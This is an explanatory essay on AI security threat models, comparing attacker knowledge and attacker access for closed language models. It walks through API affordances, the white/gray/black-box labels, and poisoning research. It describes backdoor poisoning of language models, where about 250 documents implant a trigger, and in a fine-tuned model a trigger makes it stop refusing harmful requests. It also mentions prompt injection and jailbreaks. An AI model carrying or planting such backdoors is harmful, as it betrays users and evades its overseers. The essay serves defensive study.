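# Attacker knowledge and attacker access in AI threat models

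## Knowledge, access and what a closed model exposes

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they know about it and what they can do to it. People who test the security of AI systems write one first, because saying that a model resists attack means very little unless they specify the attacker. For machine-learning models, the description is often just a single label. A *white-box* attacker has full insight into the model, a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, and a *gray-box* attacker is somewhere in between.

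The labels work well enough for a small image classifier that an attacker either has or doesn't have. They are harder to apply to commercial language models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models (the numbers, set in training, that determine what a model computes) on their own servers, and everyone else reaches these *closed models* through an interface. It isn't obvious which label fits this access. Customers know almost nothing about the model's internals, as with a black box, but some can also train the model on their own data, change how it picks its words, or see how probable each word was.

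### The terms

*Attacker knowledge* means the facts an attacker holds about the target, such as its architecture, training data, weights or defences. *Attacker access* means the interfaces the attacker can use. An attacker with a leaked design document but no working login has knowledge without access. An interface usually permits several actions, called *affordances*, such as choosing a sampling setting or training the model on chosen data. A *budget* limits how far the attacker can go with an affordance, in queries, money, time or accounts. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, shows how to write a budget into the definition of an attacker. A counter rises by one with each query, and after N queries the attacker gets nothing back.

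Model weights are unusual because having a copy of them provides both knowledge and access. Someone with a copy knows every parameter and can also run the model, compute gradients through it and retrain it on their own hardware. This overlap in the white-box case is probably why so many people treat knowledge and access as the same thing.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacker knowledge from attacker access. Its taxonomy of attacks on predictive models lists six attacker capabilities, including query access, control over part of the training data and control over the model's parameters. It classifies knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge but may have query access. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as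 the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

Other papers conflate knowledge and access, defining one in terms of the other. *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defending models against adversarial inputs, defines the attacker's knowledge as the attacker's level of access. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines each of its "access capabilities" by what the attacker knows. Even papers that clearly classify attacks by access draw the line between black-box and gray-box in different places. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) has a category called black-box "with logits", where logits are the model's raw scores for possible next words. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that use the closely related log-probabilities as gray-box.

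*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), defines black-box and white-box attackers, then separately rules out fine-tuning, access to the training data, and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer for it). These exclusions are necessary because the labels alone don't settle what an attacker can do.

### From prompt to answer

A hosted language model goes through the same steps each time it produces text, and the provider decides what customers may see or change at each step.

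Software first splits the customer's text into *tokens*, which are numbered words or word fragments. Every customer controls the prompt, though the provider may put its own instructions before it. Prefill is also added at this point, if the provider still allows it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026.

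The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the previous ones, and these intermediate values are called *activations*. Someone with activation access can read them, and in some cases change them, while the model runs. Ordinary customers can do neither. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that its authors know of no closed model that gives access to its internal states, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can access all of them.

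The last layer produces a list of numbers at the final position in the text, called the *final hidden state*. The rest of the network affects the choice of the next token only through this list. An *embedding* is a similar list that represents a whole text. Providers sell embeddings through a separate endpoint, usually from a separate model built for search, and the customer receives the list itself with no continuation of the text. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023), a survey, counted both outputs as black-box because neither reveals the model's parameters or architecture.

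Next, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix of weights to get one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Some interfaces let the customer adjust these scores with a *logit bias*, a number added to the logit of a chosen token. One of OpenAI's main interfaces accepts values from −100 to 100, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*, and the extremes effectively ban a token or force it.

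The *softmax* function then converts logits into probabilities. Write zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the *temperature*, a positive number that the customer can sometimes choose:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and suppose that, after some dubious request, the model gives a logit of 2 to "Sorry", 1 to "That" and 0 to "Sure". At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and "Sorry" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Other settings move the probabilities around:

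| Setting | "Sorry" | "That" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| T = 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| T = 1, logit bias of +3 on "Sure" | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

A low temperature widens the gaps and a high one narrows them, but no temperature changes the order of the tokens. A logit bias can change the order without changing the model's weights, and a bias of 3 makes the least likely opening the most likely one.

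*Log-probabilities* are the natural logarithms of these probabilities. At T = 1 they are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between them equal the gaps between the logits, but the absolute level of the logits cannot be recovered, because adding 10 to all three logits would give the same probabilities.

OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while current models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more. Sources differ on whether any closed model still returns log-probabilities for the full vocabulary. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reports no known example since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. Labunets and colleagues had named two services that did, Cohere and GooseAI. The difference might be due to the year between the two papers or to different definitions of "closed".

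The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The customer may be able to narrow the draw with a setting called *top-p*, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 drops "Sure" because the other two tokens already cover 91%. The system adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a special end token.

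Many providers run separate classifiers on the request, the answer or both, which can intervene before the customer reads anything. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 ships with cybersecurity classifiers, and when the model declines a request, the response includes the category of the refusal. This helps an honest developer work out what went wrong, but it also gives an attacker with no prior knowledge some information about the defences.

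Fine-tuning changes the weights that most of these steps depend on, so it doesn't belong to any one of them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model further on them, and the customer then sends prompts to the resulting model. The Gemini service that Labunets and colleagues studied took pairs of input and desired output. It let the customer choose the number of passes through the data, the batch size and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). At every step, it reported the training loss, which measures how far the model was from the desired outputs. So a fine-tuning endpoint lets its user change the model and get measurements from the training without seeing the weights.

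Few customers have all of these options, and the list has been getting shorter. According to OpenAI's reference page, support for its parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and restricted it further in July. It will accept no new self-serve jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027, though existing tuned models will run until their base models retire. "Access to a closed model" is therefore a vague description unless it specifies the model, the account and the month.

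### Two attackers

Suppose a company sells the use of a closed model, and two people mean it harm.

The *document holder* has the company's internal design documents, which describe the architecture, the sources of the training data, the training recipe, the safety training and the filters. The documents don't contain the weights or the training data. The document holder has no account and can't query the model.

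The *fine-tuning customer* has an ordinary account that includes the fine-tuning endpoint, and knows only what is in the public manual. Real customers know about as much. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a study of privacy attacks on fine-tuned models, notes that providers of closed models don't publish their fine-tuning algorithms and give users little control over the settings.

How realistic the document holder is depends on the model. Most vendors let anyone sign up as a developer, as Labunets and colleagues point out. But Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, launched in November 2026, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes, and a former employee with a folder of documents could easily be locked out of a model like that.

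Who is the more dangerous? It depends on what they are after, and three goals are enough to show it.

*Copying the model.* Let copying mean rebuilding the model to the same design. The document holder is well ahead, with the architecture and the recipe in hand, and mainly lacks the data and a very large budget for computing. NIST counts the leak of a model's architecture as a privacy compromise in its own right, so on that view the document holder has achieved part of the goal before starting. The fine-tuning customer would have to work the design out from the outside. (If a rough imitation of the model's answers would do, the customer has the better position, and can collect answers and train a *surrogate model*, a stand-in under the attacker's own control, on them. The document holder has no answers to collect.)

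*Making it misbehave.* The fine-tuning customer has a large advantage over the document holder here. The customer can try one prompt after another, or upload examples of bad behaviour and have the provider train the model on them. The document holder may know exactly where the filters are weak, but has no way to send anything through them. However, fine-tuning changes only the customer's own version of the model.

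*Recovering its training data.* Here I would split the prize, if the third person did not forbid it.

When a model is closed, an attacker with documents naming its training sources has no clear advantage over a customer who can fine-tune it, or the reverse. The document holder can download any public sources, but the documents don't give access to private ones. The fine-tuning customer can get the model to output text it memorised, including private text, without knowing where it came from. Fine-tuning can also help someone who already holds a dataset check a suspicion that the provider trained on it. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test that fine-tunes the model on that dataset and on comparison data, then compares how the model's output changes. The test needs no log-probabilities, but it assumes that fine-tuning really updates the model's parameters, and it recovers no data the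 tester didn't already have.

So the document holder is better able to copy the model, the fine-tuning customer is better able to make it misbehave, and each has the advantage on part of the training data. One attacker *dominates* another if it can obtain or do everything the other can, and neither of these two dominates the other. An ordering that leaves such pairs unranked is a *partial order*.

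The customary labels rank the two attackers, but the order depends on the definitions used. Under NIST's definitions, the document holder is gray-box, knowing the architecture but not the parameters, while the fine-tuning customer is closer to black-box, having query access but almost no knowledge of the model. Labunets and colleagues call access to a fine-tuning interface gray-box because the interface returns a loss signal. On their scale, the document holder doesn't even qualify as black-box, because they receive no output. Since the two sets of definitions rank the same attackers in opposite orders, it is unclear whether a single scale from white-box to black-box can place both.

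## The case for a single white-to-black scale

A single scale may still be useful for other purposes, even if those two attackers are hard to place on it. Most people who test models still use it, and not only out of habit. The labels are older than machine learning, though, and their meaning changed as each new field adopted them.

### Where the labels came from

Software testers used the terms "black-box" and "white-box" early. Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, covered both kinds of test design, according to a review by Faught (2002), and the second edition (Myers, 2004) has a heading for each. A black-box tester works from the outside, for example by dividing possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and trying one from each. A white-box tester reads the code and picks inputs that run as much of it as possible. Both can run the program,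 and they differ only in whether they look at the code.

Even in testing, people used "black box" and "white box" inconsistently. Pettichord, in *Thinking outside the Boxes*, recalls that several people on his project meant fairly different things by "black box testing". In web security, according to *Black Box, White Box or Glass Box Testing* (2012), "black box" meant examining a running application and "white box" meant static analysis, or examining the code without running it. By then, IBM was promoting a mixture of the two as "Glass Box".

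Cryptographers borrowed the label "black-box" from testing. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) refer to black-box testing when they introduce the black-box attacker, who sees only a cipher's inputs and outputs. They already distinguish degrees of black-box attack, in which the attacker may only watch, may choose the messages, or may choose each message based on earlier answers.

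*Design de cryptographie white box* (Hubain and Teuwen, 2016) traces the gray-box model to a kind of hardware analysis that Kocher, Jaffe and Jun developed in the late 1990s. A smartcard takes slightly different amounts of time and power depending on what it computes, so an attacker who measures them can learn about the key inside. The white-box attacker described by Chow and colleagues is much stronger. This attacker runs software with full privileges on the same machine as the encryption program, and can see and change every internal detail while the program runs with the key loaded.

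In machine learning, "white box" came to refer more to what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the white-box attacker the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, defines the setting as complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. Neither definition includes control over the running program, which was central to the cryptographic version.

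### Whoever holds the weights can compute the rest

The main argument for a single scale is that a white-box attacker can imitate every other kind of attacker. For example, a customer might find an attack on a closed model that uses prompts, log-probabilities, logit biases and fine-tuning. Someone who has the model's weights, the software that serves and fine-tunes it, and enough hardware to run both can carry out the same attack by running each of the customer's calls on their own machine.

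The holder can do better at every step. They can read the logit of every token in the vocabulary, compute the probabilities for any temperature or bias, record activations, and fine-tune with settings that no provider would offer. Nobody limits or logs their queries. To compute embeddings, they may also need the embedding model's weights. Their random draws will differ from the provider's, but they know the distribution the draws come from, so they can work out how often an attack succeeds.

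This is the *simulation argument*. If it holds, a white-box attacker is at least as powerful as any customer, so a model that withstands all white-box attacks withstands everything a customer could try. *SoK*, the 2022 survey of privacy attacks, treats the point as obvious. Carlini and colleagues rely on it to justify discussing only white-box evaluation, arguing that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers but not the reverse. Chow and colleagues reason the same way when they point out that an attacker who can read a chip's computation doesn't need to measure its power use. Eisen, one of Chow's co-authors, calls white-box attackers "strictly more powerful" in a set of slides.

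The ordering also helps catch mistakes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attack. These attacks change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker with the weights usually finds the change by following the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error the most.

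One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so attackers have no useful gradient to follow. The defence's developers combined the encoding with training on adversarial images and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But images made to fool a different model brought accuracy down to 67%. This second attack did better without using the defended model's weights, which shouldn't happen if the white-box attack is well designed.

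Athalye and colleagues built a better attack. It ran the real encoding forwards but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, which cut accuracy to 30%. Seven of the nine defences relied on unusable gradients of some kind. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

This supports the scale, but the simulation argument compares the best attack available to each attacker, while evaluators run only the attacks they have. A defence can therefore pass a white-box test because the test was weak. For this reason Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to also try attacks that don't use gradients and attacks built on a substitute model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) likewise calls for testing in both white-box and black-box settings, and warns that a defence that works only against black-box attackers may depend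 on obscurity.

### Planning for the strongest attacker

There is a case for testing a model as though an outsider had its weights, even if none does. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this idea, known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, to machine learning. They argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even in a black-box threat model, because it isn't reasonable to expect the method to stay secret. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

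Athalye and colleagues argue that any compelling threat model should at least grant the attacker knowledge of the architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to send queries. This roughly combines the document holder's folder with an ordinary customer's login, so on this view neither of the previous section's attackers is strong enough to test against.

The principle does allow some secrets. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that nobody be able to extract it by querying the system. Random noise drawn fresh for each input meets both conditions, as long as the attacker knows the distribution. If the system instead adds the same fixed list of random numbers to every output, an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so the list isn't an acceptable secret.

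They don't apply these conditions to hosted language models, but it's easy to do so for a closed model's secrets. A leaked password is easy to replace, but a provider whose weights leaked would have to train another model. The rules of a content filter are easier to change than weights, but attackers can partly infer them from refusals. A provider that relies on either secret therefore has reason to ask what would happen if attackers knew it, and a white-box test probably comes closest to answering that.

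Still, the strongest attacker isn't always the right one to plan for. Carlini and colleagues themselves expect that a spam detector whose attackers can't access the model will need a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. Chow and colleagues make a similar point about smartcards, which attackers regularly break but still give many businesses reasonable protection for little money.

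Sometimes assuming the strongest attacker makes the test pointless. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) surveys attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Its white-box attacker has the full training set and so, as the paper notes, has nothing left to infer. An assumption that the attacker knows everything must therefore exclude whatever the attacker is trying to find.

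A third argument for the scale is convenience. Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim, in which a defence keeps 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full white-box access. The phrase "full white-box access" describes the attacker, and readers can compare the accuracy with that of any other defence tested the same way. If every paper listed its own set of interfaces, a table of twenty defences might involve twenty different attackers.

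### What the weights leave out

The simulation argument works for anything the attacker can compute. Write a hosted service's answer as

y = F(θ, s, x)

where x is what the customer sends, θ is the weights, and s is everything else on the provider's side that affects the answer, such as filters, hidden instructions and stored files. Someone who holds θ and the code can compute y only if they also know s, or if s makes no difference. *SoK* allows for this in its formal version of query access, where the interface may alter its responses or withhold them depending on earlier queries.

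Suppose an attacker steals a model's weights but not the provider's separate safety classifier. The attacker can find a prompt that makes the model misbehave without the classifier, but can't compute whether the classifier would block it. A customer who knows nothing about the weights or the classifier can find out by sending the prompt to the provider's service.

An attacker who has the weights also can't read other people's data. Customers' conversations and uploaded files are stored in the provider's databases, and the attacker can extract them from the weights only if the provider trained on them and the model memorised them. The same is true of the provider's secret keys.

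A thief who retrains a stolen model to give dangerous advice doesn't change the copy that the provider's customers use. To reach those customers, an attacker needs some route into the live service. The attackers that Labunets and colleagues consider hide instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository that the victim's assistant will read. Having the weights might help them write the instructions, but wouldn't get the instructions to the assistant. An employee who can replace the served model could harm every customer at once, even without being able to read its weights.

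The change in the meaning of "white-box" since 2002 causes trouble. The white-box attacker of Chow and colleagues could alter the running program at will. Carlini and colleagues class flipping bits in the weights and planting a backdoor as capabilities, and put both out of scope for defences against altered inputs. Anyone who applies the cryptographic meaning to closed models will wrongly assume that stealing the weights lets an attacker alter the running model.

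A defender of the scale could define the white-box attacker as having all of these powers. That attacker would be at the top, but testing against them would be pointless, because someone who can rewrite the served model doesn't need to trick it. The defender could instead give the attacker who holds the weights only the filters, the hidden instructions and an ordinary account. This attacker can do whatever an ordinary customer can, which is all that a test of jailbreak resistance needs, but this definition doesn't settle how they compare with the employee.

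### The gray middle

The middle label has a different problem, which is that it covers things with little in common.

| Source | What makes an attacker gray-box |
|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | Measuring a device's timing or power use, or inducing faults in it |
| *SoK* | Knowing the architecture, some training settings or the public base model |
| Wu and Cao | Being able to query the model, and having part of its training data |
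| Labunets and colleagues | Receiving log-probabilities or a training loss |

An attacker who knows the model's architecture calls for a different response from one who receives a training loss. A provider can stop reporting the loss, but it can't undo a leak of the architecture. Using the same label for both attackers obscures this difference and doesn't show which one is more dangerous.

The usual reply is that the two ends of the scale are clear and only the middle needs a fuller description. Athalye and colleagues took roughly this position in 2018. They complained that earlier work was "often overloading the same word", and they listed what a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining the labels. The list covered the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, the randomness used at test time, and, if the weights are secret, whether the attacker can query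 the model and what it returns.

The ends of the scale are less clear than the reply assumes. Carlini and colleagues count someone who downloads an open-weight model without its training data as white-box. Under NIST's definitions the same person is gray-box, because they have the parameters but not the data. At the other end, Carlini and colleagues include access to the training data among the degrees of black-box access. Wu and Cao count access to even part of that data as gray-box, and say that some research claiming a black-box setting is really gray-box. These disagreements are fairly easy to fix, since a paper can state in one sentence whether its attacker has the training data.

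The middle of the scale is harder to fix without giving up the single line. If the weights are secret, an attacker may or may not know the architecture, the training algorithm and the training data, and may have no query access, see only the top label, or see all the logits. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible attackers, and in exactly half of the 276 pairs, each attacker has some knowledge or access that the other lacks. Readers can learn from a fuller description which of the 24 a paper covers, but the description can't put them all in order.

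The 2018 list was also written with image classifiers in mind, and it has no entry for fine-tuning the model, biasing its logits or changing its temperature. A customer of a closed model may be able to do some of these things but almost never has the weights. The scale is therefore least precise about the attackers that their providers are most likely to face.

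## The case for separate axes of knowledge and capability

Long before anyone sold access to a language model, researchers described attackers like these by asking separately what each attacker wants, knows and can do, so they did not have to rank knowledge, such as a leaked document, against access, such as a login. The approach comes from work on spam filters and network security, where an outsider can often do a lot to a system while knowing very little about it.

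### From spam filters to a formula

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. *Influence* is causative if the attacker alters the training data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes or analyses the system. *Specificity* ranges from one chosen target to any target. *Security violation* separates attacks that get something harmful past the system from attacks that cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. None of the axes describes what the attacker knows. Following standard security practice, Barreno and colleagues assumed that everyone knows the learning algorithm.

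A small model in the same paper shows why capability needs its own description. A detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, treats anything outside as abnormal, and retrains on whatever it accepts. The attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and wants it to accept a point that lies outside the sphere. So the attacker keeps submitting points at the edge of the sphere, on the side facing the target, and the centre drifts that way. If the detector started with N honest points, the i-th attack point moves the centre by 1/(N + i) of a radius, so each point achieves less than the one before. To move the centre by d radii, the attacker needs M points, where

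M ≥ N(eᵈ − 1)

With 1,000 honest points, an attacker needs about 1,700 attack points to achieve a shift of one radius, about 6,400 for two radii and about 19,000 for three. An attacker who knows everything but can submit only 1,000 points can't achieve a shift of even one radius.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) related its classes of attack to the costs for attacker and defender. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) treated knowledge separately, dividing it into knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features and of the data. It described capability by how the attacker can corrupt data. Some attackers can insert a few examples of any kind, while others can alter many examples slightly.

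One experiment by Huang and colleagues varies knowledge and capability separately. A detector learned what normal traffic looks like on a backbone network, and the attacker wanted it to miss a later flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. During the training week, the attacker added junk traffic so that large swings would look normal. The volume of junk measured capability. To vary knowledge, the researchers compared an attacker who knew nothing about the traffic, one who could see the link they were using, and one who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They admit that nobody could know that much. The attacker who could see one link and raised average traffic by 10% evaded the detector 28% of the time, up from 3.67% without poisoning. The researchers plot the results against the volume of junk, with a separate curve for each level of knowledge.

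Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, turned goal, knowledge and capability into a general model of the attacker. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, likewise tested classifiers by increasing both the attacker's knowledge and the attacker's ability to change inputs. The tidiest version comes from Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field. They write the attacker's knowledge as

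θ = (D, X, f, w)

where D is the training data, X is the set of features the model looks at, f is the learning algorithm and w is the trained parameters. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute.

| Attacker | Knowledge |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, white-box | (D, X, f, w) |
| Limited knowledge with substitute data, gray-box | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) |
| Limited knowledge with a substitute algorithm, gray-box | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) |
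| Zero knowledge, black-box | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) |

Even the "zero knowledge" attacker has an estimate of each part of the target system. As Biggio and Roli point out, anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals.

They describe capability separately, by whether the attacker can change training data or only test inputs, and by what changes the application allows. Someone disguising malware, for instance, has to keep it working. If S is the set of samples the attacker starts with and Φ(S) is every version of them the attacker could produce, the best attack is

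S* = arg max A(S′, θ), over all S′ in Φ(S)

where A measures how well the altered samples serve the attacker's goal. Capability determines the options, and knowledge determines how well the attacker can judge them. An attacker with complete knowledge and an empty Φ has nothing to choose from. An attacker with many options and little knowledge may choose badly, or have to rely on trial and error.

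The document holder and the fine-tuning customer fit this scheme fairly well. The document holder knows f and has a good description of D, but has no way to act on the model. The fine-tuning customer has only estimates of all four components of knowledge, but can change both the prompts and some of the data that trains their own copy of the model. The scheme describes knowledge and capability separately, so nobody has to combine them into one score.

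### How NIST divides them

NIST's taxonomy also separates attacker knowledge from capability for predictive models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists six capabilities. Five are query access and control over training data, model parameters, test inputs and source code. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, although it is listed as a capability, and covers attackers who can't choose the labels on the samples they poison.

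Vassilev and colleagues then match each kind of attack to the capabilities it needs. A *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen pattern appears in the input, usually needs control over both training data and test inputs, because the attacker has to plant the pattern and later present it. Every capability they list, except query access, involves changing something. They leave out read-only access to the weights or source code, although they note that it may be crucial for white-box attacks.

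The part on generative models has sections on the stages of learning, the attacker's goals and the attacker's capabilities, but none on the attacker's knowledge. The taxonomy's summary lists knowledge as a dimension for classifying attacks, so the omission may only reflect how the material is organised. Still, a threat model that followed those headings could not easily represent the document holder.

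### Poisoning with almost no knowledge

Data poisoning is the clearest reason to treat knowledge and capability as separate axes, because an attacker can tamper with a model's training data while knowing almost nothing about the model.

Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it scores every word in them as more suspicious and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. Eventually the victim is likely to switch the filter off. The attacker only needs to know which language the victim writes in. An attacker who also knows which words are common in the victim's mail can use a smaller dictionary with at least the same effect.

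Poisoning research has often assumed a better-informed attacker. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, for example, assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, but concedes that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic.

For language models, the best evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. But larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more poisoned documents. For the largest model in this study, 0.1% would have meant about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. The researchers tested whether a small fixed number would be enough.

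The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and repeated every setting three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They counted an attack as a success if *perplexity*, a measure of how hard text is to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

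The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, so the attack doesn't depend on seeing the weights.

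In Biggio and Roli's notation, every component of this attacker's knowledge has a hat and Φ is very small, but the attack still succeeds. Knowing the size of the model or of its training set would have helped very little, because the number of documents needed hardly depends on either. The attacker does need some idea of where the developer collects text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

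This doesn't prove that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. The study didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and the researchers leave open whether more complex ones would require more documents. The largest model they trained had only 13 billion parameters.

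### What outsiders can actually reach

In practice, attackers may not get this sort of access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data. About a third (32.8%) let third parties send queries and see the outputs, 25.1% gave them no access, and only 1.8% gave them full access. Another 25.1% left at least one access question blank. Most kept third parties away from the training data (71.6%) and from the model itself (75.5%).

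Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. White-box evasion, where the attacker uses the model itself to craft misleading inputs, was possible for only 4.1% of respondents' systems. The figure rose to 34.6% when the attacker didn't need the model. Query limits also differed from those in research. Of 40 papers on copying models, 25 used between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of the others who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

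The survey gives some support for describing knowledge and capability separately. In about 10% of cases, outsiders could see outputs but not choose the inputs, and 7.4% of respondents accepted queries from outsiders but didn't show them the results. Neither arrangement has an obvious place on a single scale. However, the two most common arrangements would fit on one, since outsiders either could submit queries and see the outputs or had no access at all.

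The poisoning results make one of the survey's findings less reassuring. Grosse and colleagues measure access to training data as a percentage, and suggest that most published attacks would be of limited use to an attacker who can reach 1% of a company's data. If an attack's success depends on the number of documents, 1% could be plenty, since it would have been about 1.5 million documents for the 13-billion-parameter model. The poisoning results may not apply to the other kinds of model in the survey, but threat models for language models should probably state how many training documents the attacker can reach.

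Attackers may also be able to tamper with data before a company collects it. Of the respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data, 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources.

These figures are from 2023 and describe the access companies said they allowed, not the access an intruder could gain. Grosse and colleagues also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the survey is better evidence about companies running their own models than about customers of closed ones.

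### Where a query belongs

Sending an input and reading the answer is probably the most common thing an attacker does, and the frameworks place it on different axes.

| Source | Where queries go |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Capability, as sending new inputs and possibly observing the decisions |
| Biggio, Fumera and Roli | Knowledge, as the feedback available from the classifier |
| Biggio and Roli | Knowledge, in the descriptions of gray-box and black-box attackers |
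| Vassilev and colleagues | Capability, as "query access" |
| Grosse and colleagues | Both, since one table's caption names the model's outputs under each |

This can change how people compare results. Suppose two teams test the same defence, one allowing the attacker 100 queries and the other a million. Under Huang's scheme, the two attackers differ in capability and may have the same knowledge. Biggio, Fumera and Roli count feedback as knowledge, so under their scheme the attackers differ in knowledge. A reader who wants to hold knowledge constant will group the tests differently depending on which paper they follow. If something as basic as a query limit fits on either axis, a critic might reasonably doubt that the axes are separate.

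The ability to send a query is a capability, and whatever the attacker learns from the answer becomes knowledge. Barreno and colleagues came close to this distinction in 2006, when they described attackers who probe a system to discover information about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) makes the related point that an attacker can gain white-box knowledge by first reverse-engineering the model. Attackers can also use the answers to their queries to train a surrogate.

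Two attackers with the same kind of access may also need very different numbers of probes, depending on what they know. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary a classifier uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the algorithm may need only a few. Suppose a filter gives each message a whole-number score from 1 to 1,000 and accepts everything below some cut-off, and two attackers can each choose the scores of their test messages. The attacker who knows there is a single cut-off can find it in 10 queries by halving the range each time, but the one who doesn't know how the filter uses the scores has to try all 1,000 to be sure which ones it accepts.

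This reply keeps the two axes separate by using them to describe an attacker at the start of an attack. Knowledge is what the attacker has before the first query, and capability is what they can do from then on, including how many queries they can send. The threat model has to specify when the attack starts, because the attacker's knowledge changes afterwards. If queries are unlimited, the attacker's initial knowledge may not matter for long.

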